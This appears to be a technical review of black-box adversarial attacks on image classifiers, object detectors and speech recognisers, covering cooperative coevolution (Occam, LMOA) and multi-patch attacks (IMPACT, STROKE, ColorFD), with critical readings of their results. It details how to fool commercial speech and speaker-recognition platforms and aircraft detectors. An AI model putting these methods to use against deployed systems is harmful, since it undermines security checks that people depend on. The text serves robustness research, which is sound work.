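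The table gives average interactions on ImageNet. The skip gradient method and the variance-reduced attack are designed to produce perturbations that transfer to other networks.

| Attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.422 | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| Skip gradient method | −0.012 | 0.037 | 0.395 | 0.308 |
| Variance-reduced attack | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.137 |

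The scale of these figures is hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the experiments, the units are the 256 cells of a 16 × 16 grid. If 0.926 were the average for each pair of cells, the formula would imply that a cell's effect among all the others exceeds its effect alone by an implausible average of 236 points of raw score. The figures were probably not divided by the number of other cells, in which case a cell lowers the margin by about 0.9 more in the finished perturbation than alone.

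Of the attacks compared, PGD produced perturbations with the largest interactions on all four networks. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that repeated gradient steps fit a perturbation too closely to the network that produced it. When they penalised interaction during the attack, the perturbations transferred better. For example, the success rate on Inception-v4 of perturbations made on DenseNet-201 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) acknowledges that the earlier work had not proved the link between interaction and transfer, and offers a proof. An attack can succeed with less interaction than PGD produces, so finding interaction in a perturbation doesn't show that the attack needed it.

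### Limits, targets and region sizes

The two bodies of evidence concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. SimBA, the block search and GreedyPixel all test each new change together with those already accepted, so they can make progress without separable regions as long as some next change helps. The positive interactions that Wang, Ren and colleagues measured may make such a search easier, since accepted changes make later ones more effective.

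A stricter test of separability would choose every change from its effect on the original image alone and then apply all the changes at once, as a single gradient step does. In the experiment by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, one step of 0.05 usually fooled the classifier even when many of the step's signs were wrong. Untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of this size therefore often succeed without coordinating the changes.

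Smaller perturbation limits should weaken interactions between changes. Wang, Ren and colleagues show that for small changes $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, the interaction is approximately $\delta_a H_{ab} \delta_b$, where $H_{ab}$ measures how the slope for one value changes as the other moves. Halving both changes roughly halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter. (This is only a rough guide for networks built from linear pieces, where the slope changes abruptly.) The block search's lower success rate at a limit of 0.01 is therefore more likely due to too few queries than to a greater need for coordination. At a similarly tight limit, GreedyPixel's success rate rose from 60.0% to 99.9% with more queries alone, which fits this explanation.

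Almost none of the targeted attacks required learning how pairs of changes work together, though doing so may save some queries. CMA-ES succeeded on every image only with a full covariance matrix, which suggests that coordination helps. But the block search, which learns nothing about pairs, succeeded on 99.9% of images with the same network, perturbation limit and query budget. Its median was 5,373 queries, compared with 4,692 for the full CMA-ES.

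The size of the regions affects how much coordination the search has to discover. According to Wang, Ren and colleagues, neighbouring units usually interact much more than distant ones, so a block that changes as a whole already contains many of the strongest interactions. SimBA's waves extend this to the entire image, which each wave changes in a fixed pattern. They lowered the median for targeted attacks from the pixel version's 7,038 queries to 4,854, but still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) found that directions derived from the gradients of many images did no better in general than well-chosen waves, and suggests that a SimBA-style search can do little better with one fixed set of directions.

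If two neighbouring pixels both need to become brighter, changing them together saves queries even if their effects simply add up. The success of attacks that change pixels in blocks is therefore not in itself evidence that the pixels interact.

Coordination is more likely to matter when the attacker can change only a few pixels. An $L_\infty$ limit applies to each value separately, whereas an $L_0$ limit caps the number of pixels changed, so changing one leaves fewer changes for the rest. If the limit is ten pixels and their effects are additive, the attacker can still rank the pixels separately and change the top ten, but if the effects interact, the best group of ten may not include the best single pixel.

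GreedyPixel's results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this but don't establish it. At a limit of 4/255, it succeeded on 97.6% of images when it could change half of the pixels and on 29.9% when it could change a tenth. At that limit, changing a tenth of the pixels may not be enough, however well the attacker chooses them. When the colours could change by any amount, GreedyPixel used 318 queries on average, enough to try about 40 pixels. BruSLe, a sparse attack based on Bayesian optimisation, succeeded on 98.7% of images with ten pixels. GreedyPixel stops at its first success and doesn't undo unnecessary changes, so better coordination is only one possible reason for the difference.

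Word substitutions are also sparse changes, and the evidence that they interact is somewhat stronger. Yoo and colleagues found that keeping the eight best texts at each step, instead of only the best one, raised the success rate by a few percentage points. If each substitution had the same effect whatever the other words were, keeping only the best text would lose nothing. The limits on meaning and grammar could explain part of the gain, because one substitution can rule out another.

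Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggested that searching one direction at a time might work for speech, but left this for future research. Interactions between changes could well be stronger in speech than in images, because a recogniser's output for each sound depends on the sounds around it, and a targeted attack has to change a whole sequence of words. Running the four-margin test on pairs of short audio segments would show how far apart two changes have to be to act independently.

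## How does cooperative coevolution split a perturbation into parts and recombine them?

Cooperative coevolution divides the variables into groups, searches each group separately, and scores each candidate part by inserting it into a complete input. It is a compromise between changing a whole input at once and testing one small change at a time. *A cooperative coevolutionary approach to function optimization* (Potter and De Jong, 1994) introduced the method for general optimisation problems, and attack designers adopted it much later.

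### One cycle, step by step

1. The algorithm divides the variables into groups and starts a population for each group. It also keeps a context vector, a complete perturbation that holds the current best version of every part.
2. It takes the first group and produces candidates for that group's variables only.
3. It inserts each candidate into the context vector in place of the current part, queries the model with the complete input, and gives the resulting score to the candidate.
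4. It writes the best part into the context vector and moves on to the next group. When every group has had a turn, the cycle is over and the next one begins.

In this invented example, the two groups are the top and bottom halves of an image. The context vector starts with parts T0 and B0.

| Query | Top | Bottom | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | T0 | B0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | T1 | B0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | T2 | B0 | 0.30 |
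| 3 | T3 | B0 | 0.52 |
| 4 | T2 | B1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | T2 | B2 | 0.14 |
| 6 | T2 | B3 | 0.26 |

T2 enters the context vector after the third query and B2 after the sixth, which lowers the margin from 0.50 to 0.14. The search has tried only seven of the 16 possible pairs. T3 did badly with B0, but it might have worked well with B2. The next cycle tests new top halves with B2, so the search can find one that works better with that bottom half.

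With $m$ groups, $\lambda$ candidates per group and $k$ sets of partners for each candidate, a cycle costs

$$Q = m \lambda k$$

queries. Ten groups with 30 candidates each take 300 queries with one set of partners and 1,500 with five. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore allows 33 full cycles or only six. An undivided search with 30 candidates per generation would get ten generations from the same 300 queries, each of them covering every variable.

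Splitting doesn't automatically make these queries more informative. Suppose the margin is linear in the variables. For the same number of random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is $\sqrt{10}$ times larger in a group with a tenth of the variables, but that group typically contains only $1/\sqrt{10}$ of the gradient's length. These factors cancel, so a step of a given $L_2$ length lowers the margin by the same amount with or without splitting.

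Dividing the variables into groups leaves fewer covariance entries to learn: a covariance matrix for 1,000 variables has 500,500 distinct entries, while the matrices for ten groups of 100 have 50,500 in total. This also saves computation. In *Advancing CMA-ES with Learning-Based Cooperative Coevolution for Scalable Optimization*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report that on test functions of about 1,000 variables, undivided CMA-ES took 450 seconds per run and a version that divided the variables into groups took 84. In a label-only attack, changing one part at a time is also less likely to make a successful adversarial example fail, although taking smaller steps would help in the same way.

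### Which variables belong together?

The original method put each variable in its own group. According to Guo and colleagues, later tests and theory suggested that this can create false optima, where changing any one variable doesn't improve the result but changing several together could. In *Cooperative Coevolution* (2000), Potter and De Jong looked for ways to let useful parts emerge during the search instead of having a designer define them. Most later work still uses a grouping rule.

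Fixed grouping keeps the same groups throughout, for example square blocks of an image or short stretches of sound. It needs no extra queries and suits inputs in which neighbouring values interact most. But two interacting values on opposite sides of a border never share a group.

Random grouping redraws the groups every cycle, which works well for bringing pairs of variables together but poorly for larger sets. With ten equal groups, two given variables have about a one in ten chance of sharing a group in any cycle, and a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 33 cycles. Over the same 33 cycles, the chance is 28% for three variables and about 0.3% for five.

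Variance-based grouping uses the variances that an evolution strategy has already learned, so it needs no extra queries. The algorithm ranks the variables by variance. Min-variance grouping puts neighbours in the ranking together, while max-variance grouping spreads high and low variances across every group. With six variables numbered by rank and two groups, the first rule gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second might give {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Similar variances suggest that variables need steps of similar size, but they are weak evidence that the variables interact.

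Interaction-based grouping first runs the pairwise test from the last section, or a faster version of it, and groups the variables that appear to interact. Guo and colleagues tested four such methods and found that the median number of extra evaluations they needed ranged from 4,100 to 128,000, out of a total budget of 200,000.

In a label-only attack, the test would also miss the interactions that matter, which are those that determine where the boundary lies. The attack's objective is a distance, and squared distance is a sum over the variables, so the test would find no interaction among inputs with the wanted label and would get infinite values for all other inputs.

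No grouping rule is best for every problem, so an algorithm can also switch between rules during the search. Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to choose among random, min-variance and max-variance grouping. It outperformed an older, hand-designed selection method on 11 of 15 test functions, including all seven used in training. On the other eight, it did better on four, tied on three and did worse on one.

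### Parts that suit average partners

A part's score also depends on the parts it is combined with. Suppose a perturbation has three candidate top halves and three candidate bottom halves, and each pair has the payoff shown below, where higher is better.

| | Bottom 1 | Bottom 2 | Bottom 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Top 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Top 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

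The best pair is Top 1 with Bottom 1, which scores 11. But Top 1 does terribly with Bottom 2, so a search that scores each part by its average result ranks Top 3 highest. Bottom 3 has the best average of the columns, at 3.7, so the two populations converge on Top 3 with Bottom 3, which scores 5. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which the search selects parts that do tolerably with many partners over parts that do very well with the right one.

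Scoring each part only with the current best partner doesn't solve the problem. If the context vector holds Top 3 and Bottom 3, switching to Top 2 raises the payoff from 5 to 6, and switching to Bottom 2 then raises it to 7. The search stops there because changing either half alone lowers the payoff. It can reach 11 only by changing both halves at once.

One remedy is to test each part with several partners and keep its best result instead of its average. Top 1 would then score 11, Top 2 would score 7 and Top 3 would score 5. This works only if the sample includes the right partner, and noisy scores make it less reliable still. If only one of 30 bottom halves suits Top 1, five different partners chosen at random have a one-in-six chance of including it. Using five partners also increases a ten-group cycle from 300 queries to 1,500. Testing all pairs of two populations of 30 takes 900 queries,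 and testing every combination of ten such populations would take about 590 trillion.

A compromise that takes fewer queries is to test each part with the current best partners and one random set, which uses 600 queries a cycle. An algorithm can also keep a small archive of partners that have revealed differences between candidates. The number of queries then depends on how many of these partners each candidate is tested with. Regrouping needs no extra partners. If both halves fall into the same group, a single candidate can change them together, but the group is then larger and harder to search.

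### Occam: nearly 100,000 variables of sound

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, used cooperative coevolution to attack systems that transcribe speech or identify speakers. They count nearly 100,000 variables in a typical recording, which is about six seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second. Their attack, Occam, uses only the final transcript or the speaker's identity. Like the label-only attack on face recognition, it starts from an input that already gives the wanted answer and works back toward the original recording.

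Each cycle begins with a binary search back to the decision boundary. The algorithm then divides the samples into groups and searches one group at a time, using CMA-ES with one parent and one child. It inserts each child into the current recording. If the complete recording still produces the target output and is closer to the original, the child replaces its parent and the next trial builds on it. After a set number of trials, the algorithm moves on to the next group.

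These greedy updates save queries because each child has only one set of partners, the rest of the current recording, and the algorithm can discard a child that is farther from the original without querying the model. But Occam has no populations of parts that adapt to one another. It in effect searches one recording group by group, so it can get stuck like the search that stopped at a payoff of 7, though it can escape by redrawing the groups.

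Occam chooses its grouping from a pool of four rules: fixed, random, min-variance and max-variance. After a cycle, rule $j$ receives a credit $r_j$, the relative fall in distance divided by the number of groups. The probability of choosing it for the next cycle is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r_i}}.$$

As printed, the formula makes the choice among the rules almost random. If a rule reduces the distance by 8% with four groups, its credit is 0.02. With the other credits at zero, the probability of choosing it rises only from 25% to 25.4%.

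The number of groups adapts more strongly. Occam starts with one group and tries half and twice the current number in a pilot test, which searches only one of the new groups. Suppose a cycle with four groups reduces the distance by 8%, or 2% per group. If one of eight groups then achieves 3% in a pilot, the algorithm switches to eight. The pilot takes few queries but can mislead, because the group it tests may be unusual, such as a stretch of silence. The algorithm also keeps each pilot result until the number of groups changes, but updates the figure for the current number every cycle. Since progress slows during a search, an old pilot result can exceed the current figure merely because it was measured earlier.

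### Occam against undivided CMA-ES

Zheng and colleagues measured distortion by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original recording with that of the perturbation, so a higher value means a fainter perturbation. The table gives averages in decibels over ten examples per system. The undivided CMA-ES is the face-recognition attack without its coarse grid.

| Test | Queries | Occam | Undivided CMA-ES | Boundary Attack | Differential evolution |
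|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial speech recognisers, targeted | about 30,000 | 14.37 | 7.11 | 8.53 | 6.37 |
| Commercial speaker recognition | about 10,000 | 14.07 | 8.05 | 7.87 | 4.52 |
| DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, targeted | 100,000 to 200,000 | 12.65 | 0.85 | 5.41 | −0.73 |
| The five speech recognisers, untargeted | 200 | 32.36 | 31.03 | 24.55 | 17.90 |

All four attacks start from successful examples and succeeded every time, so they differ only in distortion. On the commercial speech recognisers, Occam's average perturbation had about 4% of the original audio's power, compared with 19% for undivided CMA-ES. People can hear this difference. In a test with 30 volunteers, 37% of responses reported hearing speech in altered recordings at 14 decibels, compared with 85% at 8 decibels.

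Results also varied widely between target phrases. In a larger test of 60 phrases on one system, every attack succeeded, but the results ranged from 9.07 to 38.07 decibels, with an average of 17.27. Averages over ten examples are therefore uncertain, although Occam's lead in the targeted tests is large and appears on every system.

Zheng and colleagues credit cooperative coevolution for this lead, but the attacks they compare differ in more than grouping. They removed the coarse grid, the component that had helped most on faces, because it interpolates in two directions and sound has only one. A grid along the time axis was possible, but it might not suit speech because smooth interpolation removes high frequencies. Occam also repeats its binary search every cycle, unlike the face-recognition attack.

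The undivided attack may also have had unsuitable settings. On faces, it beat the Boundary Attack even without the grid. Here it lost to the Boundary Attack on the commercial speech recognisers and did much worse on DeepSpeech, where its perturbation still had 82% of the original's power after at least 100,000 queries.

Zheng and colleagues explain the near-tie in the untargeted test by arguing that untargeted attacks are easy enough to solve without decomposition. But the two attacks were also still similar at 200 queries, because Occam had hardly begun to divide the problem. It starts with a single group and uses about 30 trials per group, so 200 queries cover only about six turns. Their similar performance at this stage is some evidence that grouping helps later, but the repeated binary searches could also explain the later gap.

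Zheng and colleagues describe reducing the CMA-ES covariance matrix to its diagonal, which discards dependencies between variables. Their suggestion that CMA-ES did better than differential evolution because it learned those dependencies is therefore also doubtful. With a diagonal matrix, putting interacting samples in the same group lets the search change them together by chance, but it can't learn to do so.

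Occam's examples were also fragile. Averaging each sample with its two neighbours reduced success on one system from 10 out of 10 to 2 out of 10, and averaging with three neighbours on each side reduced it to zero. Comparing the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole distinguished all the altered speech commands from natural ones. This check worked less well for speaker recognition, where 80% of the attacks still succeeded after a random split.

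### LMOA: discarding variables

A search can also shrink the problem by leaving out variables that seem unimportant. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes such an attack, LMOA, which does not use cooperative coevolution.

LMOA first runs the image through a substitute model and computes an attention map, which marks the regions that most influenced the substitute's prediction. It can change pixels only where the map is not zero. The search then minimises both the true class's probability and the $L_2$ size of the perturbation. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The search produces a set of candidates that trade off these two quantities, and the attack takes from it a small perturbation that fools the model.

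Each number in an LMOA candidate is a switch, 0 or 1, multiplied by an amount of change. Two small neural networks learn to compress the switches and amounts of the best candidates, and LMOA breeds some of the children from the compressed codes. If successful candidates tend to change certain positions together, a code can capture that pattern. LMOA can therefore learn some coordination across the whole region, whereas a search by groups has to find it within each group or over repeated cycles.

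With 50 candidates and 200 generations, or 10,000 queries per image, LMOA reduced the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers from 77.1% and 78.4% to zero on 2,000 images. The perturbations had average $L_2$ sizes of 3.96 and 4.06. If $L_2$ size was measured on the same scale for both methods, SimBA's pixel version produced perturbations of about the same size on a similar network with a sixth of the queries, without using an attention map or a population.

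The paper's comparison with other attacks is less useful. It lists the Boundary Attack at 125,000 queries and a classifier accuracy of 30%. That attack starts from an image the model already gets wrong, so the accuracy figure must depend on a distance limit or some other condition that did not apply to LMOA.

A closer comparison is with a multiobjective attack that divides the image into blocks. Of 30 images, the two classifiers still got two and five right under that attack, and none under LMOA. But the two attacks also use different optimisers. To test the attention map alone, Wang and colleagues ran the same optimiser with and without it on one randomly chosen image, and the perturbation looked fainter with the map. One image isn't enough to tell how often this happens or how often the map excludes pixels that the attack needs.

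### Tests of decomposition alone

Neither attack study isolates the effect of dividing the search. For Occam, the obvious control is the same algorithm with the number of groups fixed at one. The result would be easy to interpret because the study already uses equal query budgets. Zheng and colleagues don't report this control or test the four grouping rules separately.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison on a different problem in *Training Quantized Deep Neural Networks via Cooperative Coevolution*. They searched for low-precision versions of a network's 269,722 weights, choosing between two values for each. Their algorithm repeatedly fixed the weights on which its sampling distribution had settled fastest, about half of them, and continued searching the rest. The control restarted the same search on all the weights. After 150,000 evaluations each, their algorithm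 had 91.40% accuracy on test images and the control had 89.40%. On the training images, which the search was optimising for, the gain was only 0.45 percentage points. The paper gives one result for each version, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Guo and colleagues found less support for splitting on their 15 test functions. Their learned grouping method beat ordinary CMA-ES on nine functions and lost on three. It won six and lost seven against LM-CMA, which keeps all the variables together but stores only a compact approximation of the covariance matrix. When the budget was three million evaluations instead of 200,000, most of the undivided methods did better than the grouped ones on most functions. A method like LM-CMA would be a stronger baseline for Occam than a diagonal CMA-ES, because it can represent some dependencies between distant samples without dividing the recording.

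## How are several patches placed and coloured together?

A patch attack makes the grouping problem harder because the attacker must choose where the groups lie as well as their contents. The patches can cover only a limited total area, but they can change the pixels within it by any amount. With several patches, the search has to choose how many to use and their positions, shapes and colours. The patch count and positions are integers, the colours vary almost continuously, and each extra patch adds variables.

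### How the search space grows

The table gives the number of variables for square patches that together cover about 1% of a 224 × 224 image. In the last column, patches may overlap.

| Patches | Side in pixels | Position values | Colour values, every pixel free | Colour values, one colour per patch | Ways to place the patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 1,452 | 3 | 41,209 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1,500 | 15 | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
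| 20 | 5 | 40 | 1,500 | 60 | $2 \times 10^{75}$ |

Dividing a fixed area among more patches hardly changes the number of colour values, and each patch adds only two position values. Giving each patch a single colour shortens a candidate with 20 patches from 1,540 numbers to 100, but it doesn't reduce the number of ways to arrange the patches.

If one candidate encodes all the patches, their order also causes problems. Suppose one parent lists a patch on the horse's head and then one on its leg, and the other lists the same two patches in reverse. Both produce the same image, but a child that takes its first patch from one parent and its second from the other has two copies of the same patch. Five patches can be listed in 120 orders, so crossover and differential evolution can treat candidates as very different when they are not.

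The best colour also depends on the position. In this invented example, the original image has a margin of 0.60.

| Position | Light patch | Dark patch |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Horse's head | 0.55 | −0.05 |

A search that starts with a light patch puts it in the sky. Changing only the colour or only the position then makes the result worse, so the search stops at 0.35. It can reach the dark patch on the head, which fools the model, only by changing both at once. Here position and colour interact, rather than two regions.

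### Scattered pixels and single patches

Earlier attacks mostly avoided some of these choices. Chen, Li and colleagues' DevoPatch copies patch content from the same position in another photograph, so choosing the rectangle also determines the colours. Sparse-RS searches randomly over small sets of pixels, and its patch version, Patch-RS, optimises a single contiguous patch.

In principle, scattered pixels are at least as powerful as a contiguous patch of the same area, because a scattered attack could choose the pixels that form the patch. But there are 49,284 places for a 3 × 3 patch in a 224 × 224 image and about $5.6 \times 10^{36}$ ways to choose nine separate pixels. With a limited query budget, the patch may give the better result because there are fewer options to search.

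Later attacks tried to make sparse changes less visible. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) shows two adversarial images with structural similarities to the originals of 0.998 and 0.991, where 1 means identical. Sparse-RS reached 0.867 and 0.963 on the same images, but two examples are weak evidence of a general advantage. For patches, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that CamoPatch used an evolutionary, annealing-style search. It describes attacks of this kind as matching the patch's texture to its surroundings while keeping the patch adversarial. Annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate early on, to help the search leave a local optimum.

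### Settling one factor at a time

An attack can optimise a patch's pattern first and its shape afterwards. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) tested this on a network that estimates distances from a single photograph. The attack optimised a pattern for an entire car, then used differential evolution to move points on a closed curve that marked which part to keep. Cutting the pattern down made the attack much less effective, because the pattern had been optimised for the whole car rather than for the shape that remained. The alternative treated every pixel of the mask as a variable and used a smoothing filter to gather scattered pixels into a patch. A black-box search over so many variables would need a very large number of queries.

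*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) alternates between updating the mask with the texture fixed and updating the texture with the mask fixed. The texture can therefore be revised after the mask changes, which a single pass doesn't allow. Alternation can still get stuck, as in the horse example. The paper uses it because the dependence between mask and texture can destabilise a joint search. Other researchers search jointly because of the same dependence. For example, Li, He and colleagues (2026) optimise a patch's position and colours together, under one fitness function, for systems that combine visible-light and infrared images.

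### IMPACT: one candidate for everything

Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, extend the joint approach to several patches. They argue that earlier attacks were less effective because they handled shape, location, number and content independently. Their attack combines four components:

- A compact encoding represents the mask and its content with fewer variables than separate values for every pixel would need.
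- Differential evolution searches the mask and the content together.
- An evolution strategy then refines the content.
- An aggregation algorithm merges small regions into contiguous patches with irregular outlines.

The first component can greatly reduce the number of variables in the search. The following example uses a simple encoding, not IMPACT's own. A free mask for a 224 × 224 image needs 50,176 on-off variables before colours are included, while twenty small squares with one colour each need 100 numbers in total. Merging the squares makes up for some of the lost flexibility. For example, six squares can merge into two irregular patches without separate variables for the number of patches or their shapes.

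The order of the two searches also makes sense, because position and content depend on each other most while the patches can still move. Once the mask has settled, only the colours remain to be optimised, and this is a continuous problem that suits an evolution strategy. The strategy can also correct colours that the first search chose for a slightly different mask.

The table gives IMPACT's published success rates on ImageNet with 10,000 queries, as reproduced in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives two rates, the first for 1% of the image's area and the second for 2%.

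| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, untargeted | 90.0%, 96.4% | 94.6%, 95.2% | 88.4%, 95.0% |
| Patch-RS, untargeted | 88.2%, 93.6% | 92.4%, 94.4% | 86.2%, 91.8% |
| IMPACT, targeted | 38.4%, 57.8% | 27.6%, 35.4% | 30.6%, 48.2% |
| Patch-RS, targeted | 10.8%, 20.0% | 16.6%, 30.8% | 9.2%, 17.8% |

In untargeted attacks, IMPACT's success rate is only 1 to 3 percentage points higher than that of Patch-RS, a random search with one patch, but it also needs fewer queries. At 2% of the image area, IMPACT averaged 1,044 to 1,157 queries and Patch-RS 1,191 to 1,524, with failures counted at the full budget. IMPACT's lead is usually much larger in targeted attacks, up to 38 points, but not on VGG16 at 2%. There, doubling IMPACT's budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised its success rate by 0.8 points, compared with 18 or 19 on the other two networks, so the VGG16 figure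 may be a misprint.

Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence that optimising all the factors jointly is critical. The targeted results fit that view, but IMPACT and Patch-RS differ in the number of patches, their shapes and the search algorithm. Several patches might beat one even if the attack placed them one after another.

### STROKE: one rectangle at a time

Gupta and colleagues tried this simpler approach with STROKE, which covers parts of the image with thin, single-colour rectangles, or strokes. It fixes their length and width in advance and chooses only the position, angle and colour, which take six numbers per stroke. It works in two phases.

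1. To add a stroke, the algorithm draws 25 at random, queries the model with each, and keeps the one that gives the true class the lowest probability. It keeps the best of the 25 even if that stroke makes the result worse than before.
2. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, or their number reaches a limit, the algorithm starts refining. It removes one stroke, leaves the others in place and tests 25 replacements. It keeps a replacement only if the result improves, then moves on to the next stroke.

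The remaining strokes act as the context vector from cooperative coevolution, but the search keeps no population of strokes. In the main untargeted attack at 2% of the area, each stroke measures 24 × 2 pixels, so about 21 non-overlapping strokes fill that area. Together they have 126 variables, but the search changes at most six at a time. Adding all 21 strokes takes 525 queries.

Gupta and colleagues reran IMPACT and Patch-RS on the same images and hardware, and counted queries the same way for both. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with patches covering a nominal 2% of the image area, counting each failed attack as the full 10,000 queries.

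| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE and IMPACT need almost the same number of queries, but STROKE is about 100 times faster. This speed difference matters most to an evaluator who runs the model locally. If queries to a remote model ran one at a time and took 0.1 seconds each, STROKE would take about 80 seconds per image and IMPACT about 106.

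The difference in success rates is less reliable, because STROKE has no area limit for individual images. It starts refining when the average coverage over all test images reaches the threshold, and that average includes images on which the attack has already succeeded and stopped. If 90% of the images succeeded with an average coverage of 0.5%, the others could average 15.5% before the overall average reached 2%.

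The effect is clearest on VGG16, where STROKE succeeded on every image with a mean of 176 queries at the nominal 2%. That is about eight strokes per image, or less than 0.8% of the area. The average coverage can't have reached 2%, so unless the algorithm reached its limit on the number of strokes, it never started refining and kept adding strokes to the difficult images. An image that took 1,500 queries would have 60 strokes, covering up to 5.7% of its area. IMPACT and Patch-RS kept to their stated area limits.

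STROKE's targeted results are mixed compared with IMPACT's. At 2% and 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 80.0% of images for VGG16 and 70.8% for ViT, well above IMPACT's published rates. On ResNet-50 it reached only 43.0%, against IMPACT's 57.8%. IMPACT also did better in targeted attacks on CIFAR-100, with 90.1% against 80.8%. These figures come from separate experiments, and the set-up can make a large difference. When Gupta and colleagues reran Patch-RS against ViT at 2%, it needed 2,915 queries on average instead of the published 1,524. They didn't rerun IMPACT's targeted attacks, where a joint search seems most likely to help.

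The tests of STROKE's own components are more informative. On ResNet-50 with strokes of 18 × 2 pixels, refinement raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% threshold and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. Placing strokes one at a time therefore leaves room for improvement, especially when the area is small. However, the version without refinement stopped when it had finished adding strokes, so it used fewer queries. Restarting it with the unused queries might have achieved some of the same gain.

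Choosing the colour along with the position also helped. With random colours instead of white, the attack's success rate rose from 95.2% to 98.4% on ResNet-50 and from 91.4% to 95.2% on ViT, and it needed fewer queries on both models.

The results on shape are harder to interpret. On ResNet-50, strokes of 18 × 2 pixels succeeded on 99.4% of images and squares of 6 × 6 on 93.0%, although both cover 36 pixels. This suggests that long, thin shapes work better than compact ones, but circles, which are also compact and cover almost the same area, succeeded on 96.8% and needed half as many queries as the squares (742 instead of 1,485). A small circle and a randomly rotated small square are nearly the same shape, so such a large gap suggests variation between runs or an unreported difference in the set-up.

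STROKE also fooled two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on every image, with means of 381 and 243 queries, fewer than the ordinary network needed. They had been trained against small changes limited in $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ size, which does little to protect against a large change to a few pixels. PatchGuard, a defence against patches, reduced the success rate to 55.2% on another network and raised the mean to 4,817 queries.

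### Which patch earned the score?

When one candidate contains many patches, a single score can't be used to tell which of them helped. This credit assignment problem gets worse when a picture contains several objects to attack. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied it on aerial photographs, using detectors that mark each aircraft with a box and a confidence score. The attack places four single-colour squares on each aircraft to make the detector miss it. Each square has two numbers for position and three for colour, so each aircraft adds 20 variables and a candidate for ten aircraft has 200.

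ColorFD searches by differential evolution. In this invented example with three aircraft, lower confidence is better for the attacker.

| Candidate | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Child | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| Parent with the child's patches on aircraft 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| The same, with the child's patches on aircraft 3 too | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

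Ordinary differential evolution compares only the totals, so it would discard the child because of aircraft 2 and lose both improvements. ColorFD also scores each aircraft separately. If the child's total is worse, ColorFD goes through the aircraft one by one. When the child did at least as well on an aircraft, the algorithm copies the child's patches for that aircraft into the parent, queries the detector again, and keeps the change unless the total rises. In the example, two extra queries lower the total from 1.70 to 1.20.

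This method works well if patches on one aircraft hardly affect the detection of another, and the extra query catches cases where they do. It can also use many queries, since each rejected child may take one more query per aircraft.

ColorFD scores the four squares on an aircraft together, so a useless square can be kept if the other three work well. Removing each square in turn would take four queries, but the results could mislead. Suppose the confidence is 0.90 without patches, 0.20 with either of two patches alone and 0.15 with both. Removing either patch from the pair raises the confidence by only 0.05, so neither looks important, although each lowers it by 0.70 on its own. Averaging a patch's effect over all combinations of the others would be fairer, but it would take 16 queries for four patches and more than two million for STROKE's 21 strokes. STROKE's refinement avoids this calculation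 by testing whether replacing one stroke improves the result while the others stay the same.

Guo and colleagues tested ColorFD on 100 images with 407 aircraft. The table gives the share of aircraft that each detector missed. Bbox-Att is an earlier patch attack that also uses differential evolution.

| Attack | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
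| Bbox-Att | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| ColorFD, free placement | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD, key regions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

ColorFD clearly beats Bbox-Att, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring each aircraft separately, because Bbox-Att evolves a patch's texture while ColorFD places several plain squares. A direct test would run ColorFD with ordinary selection, but Guo and colleagues don't report one.

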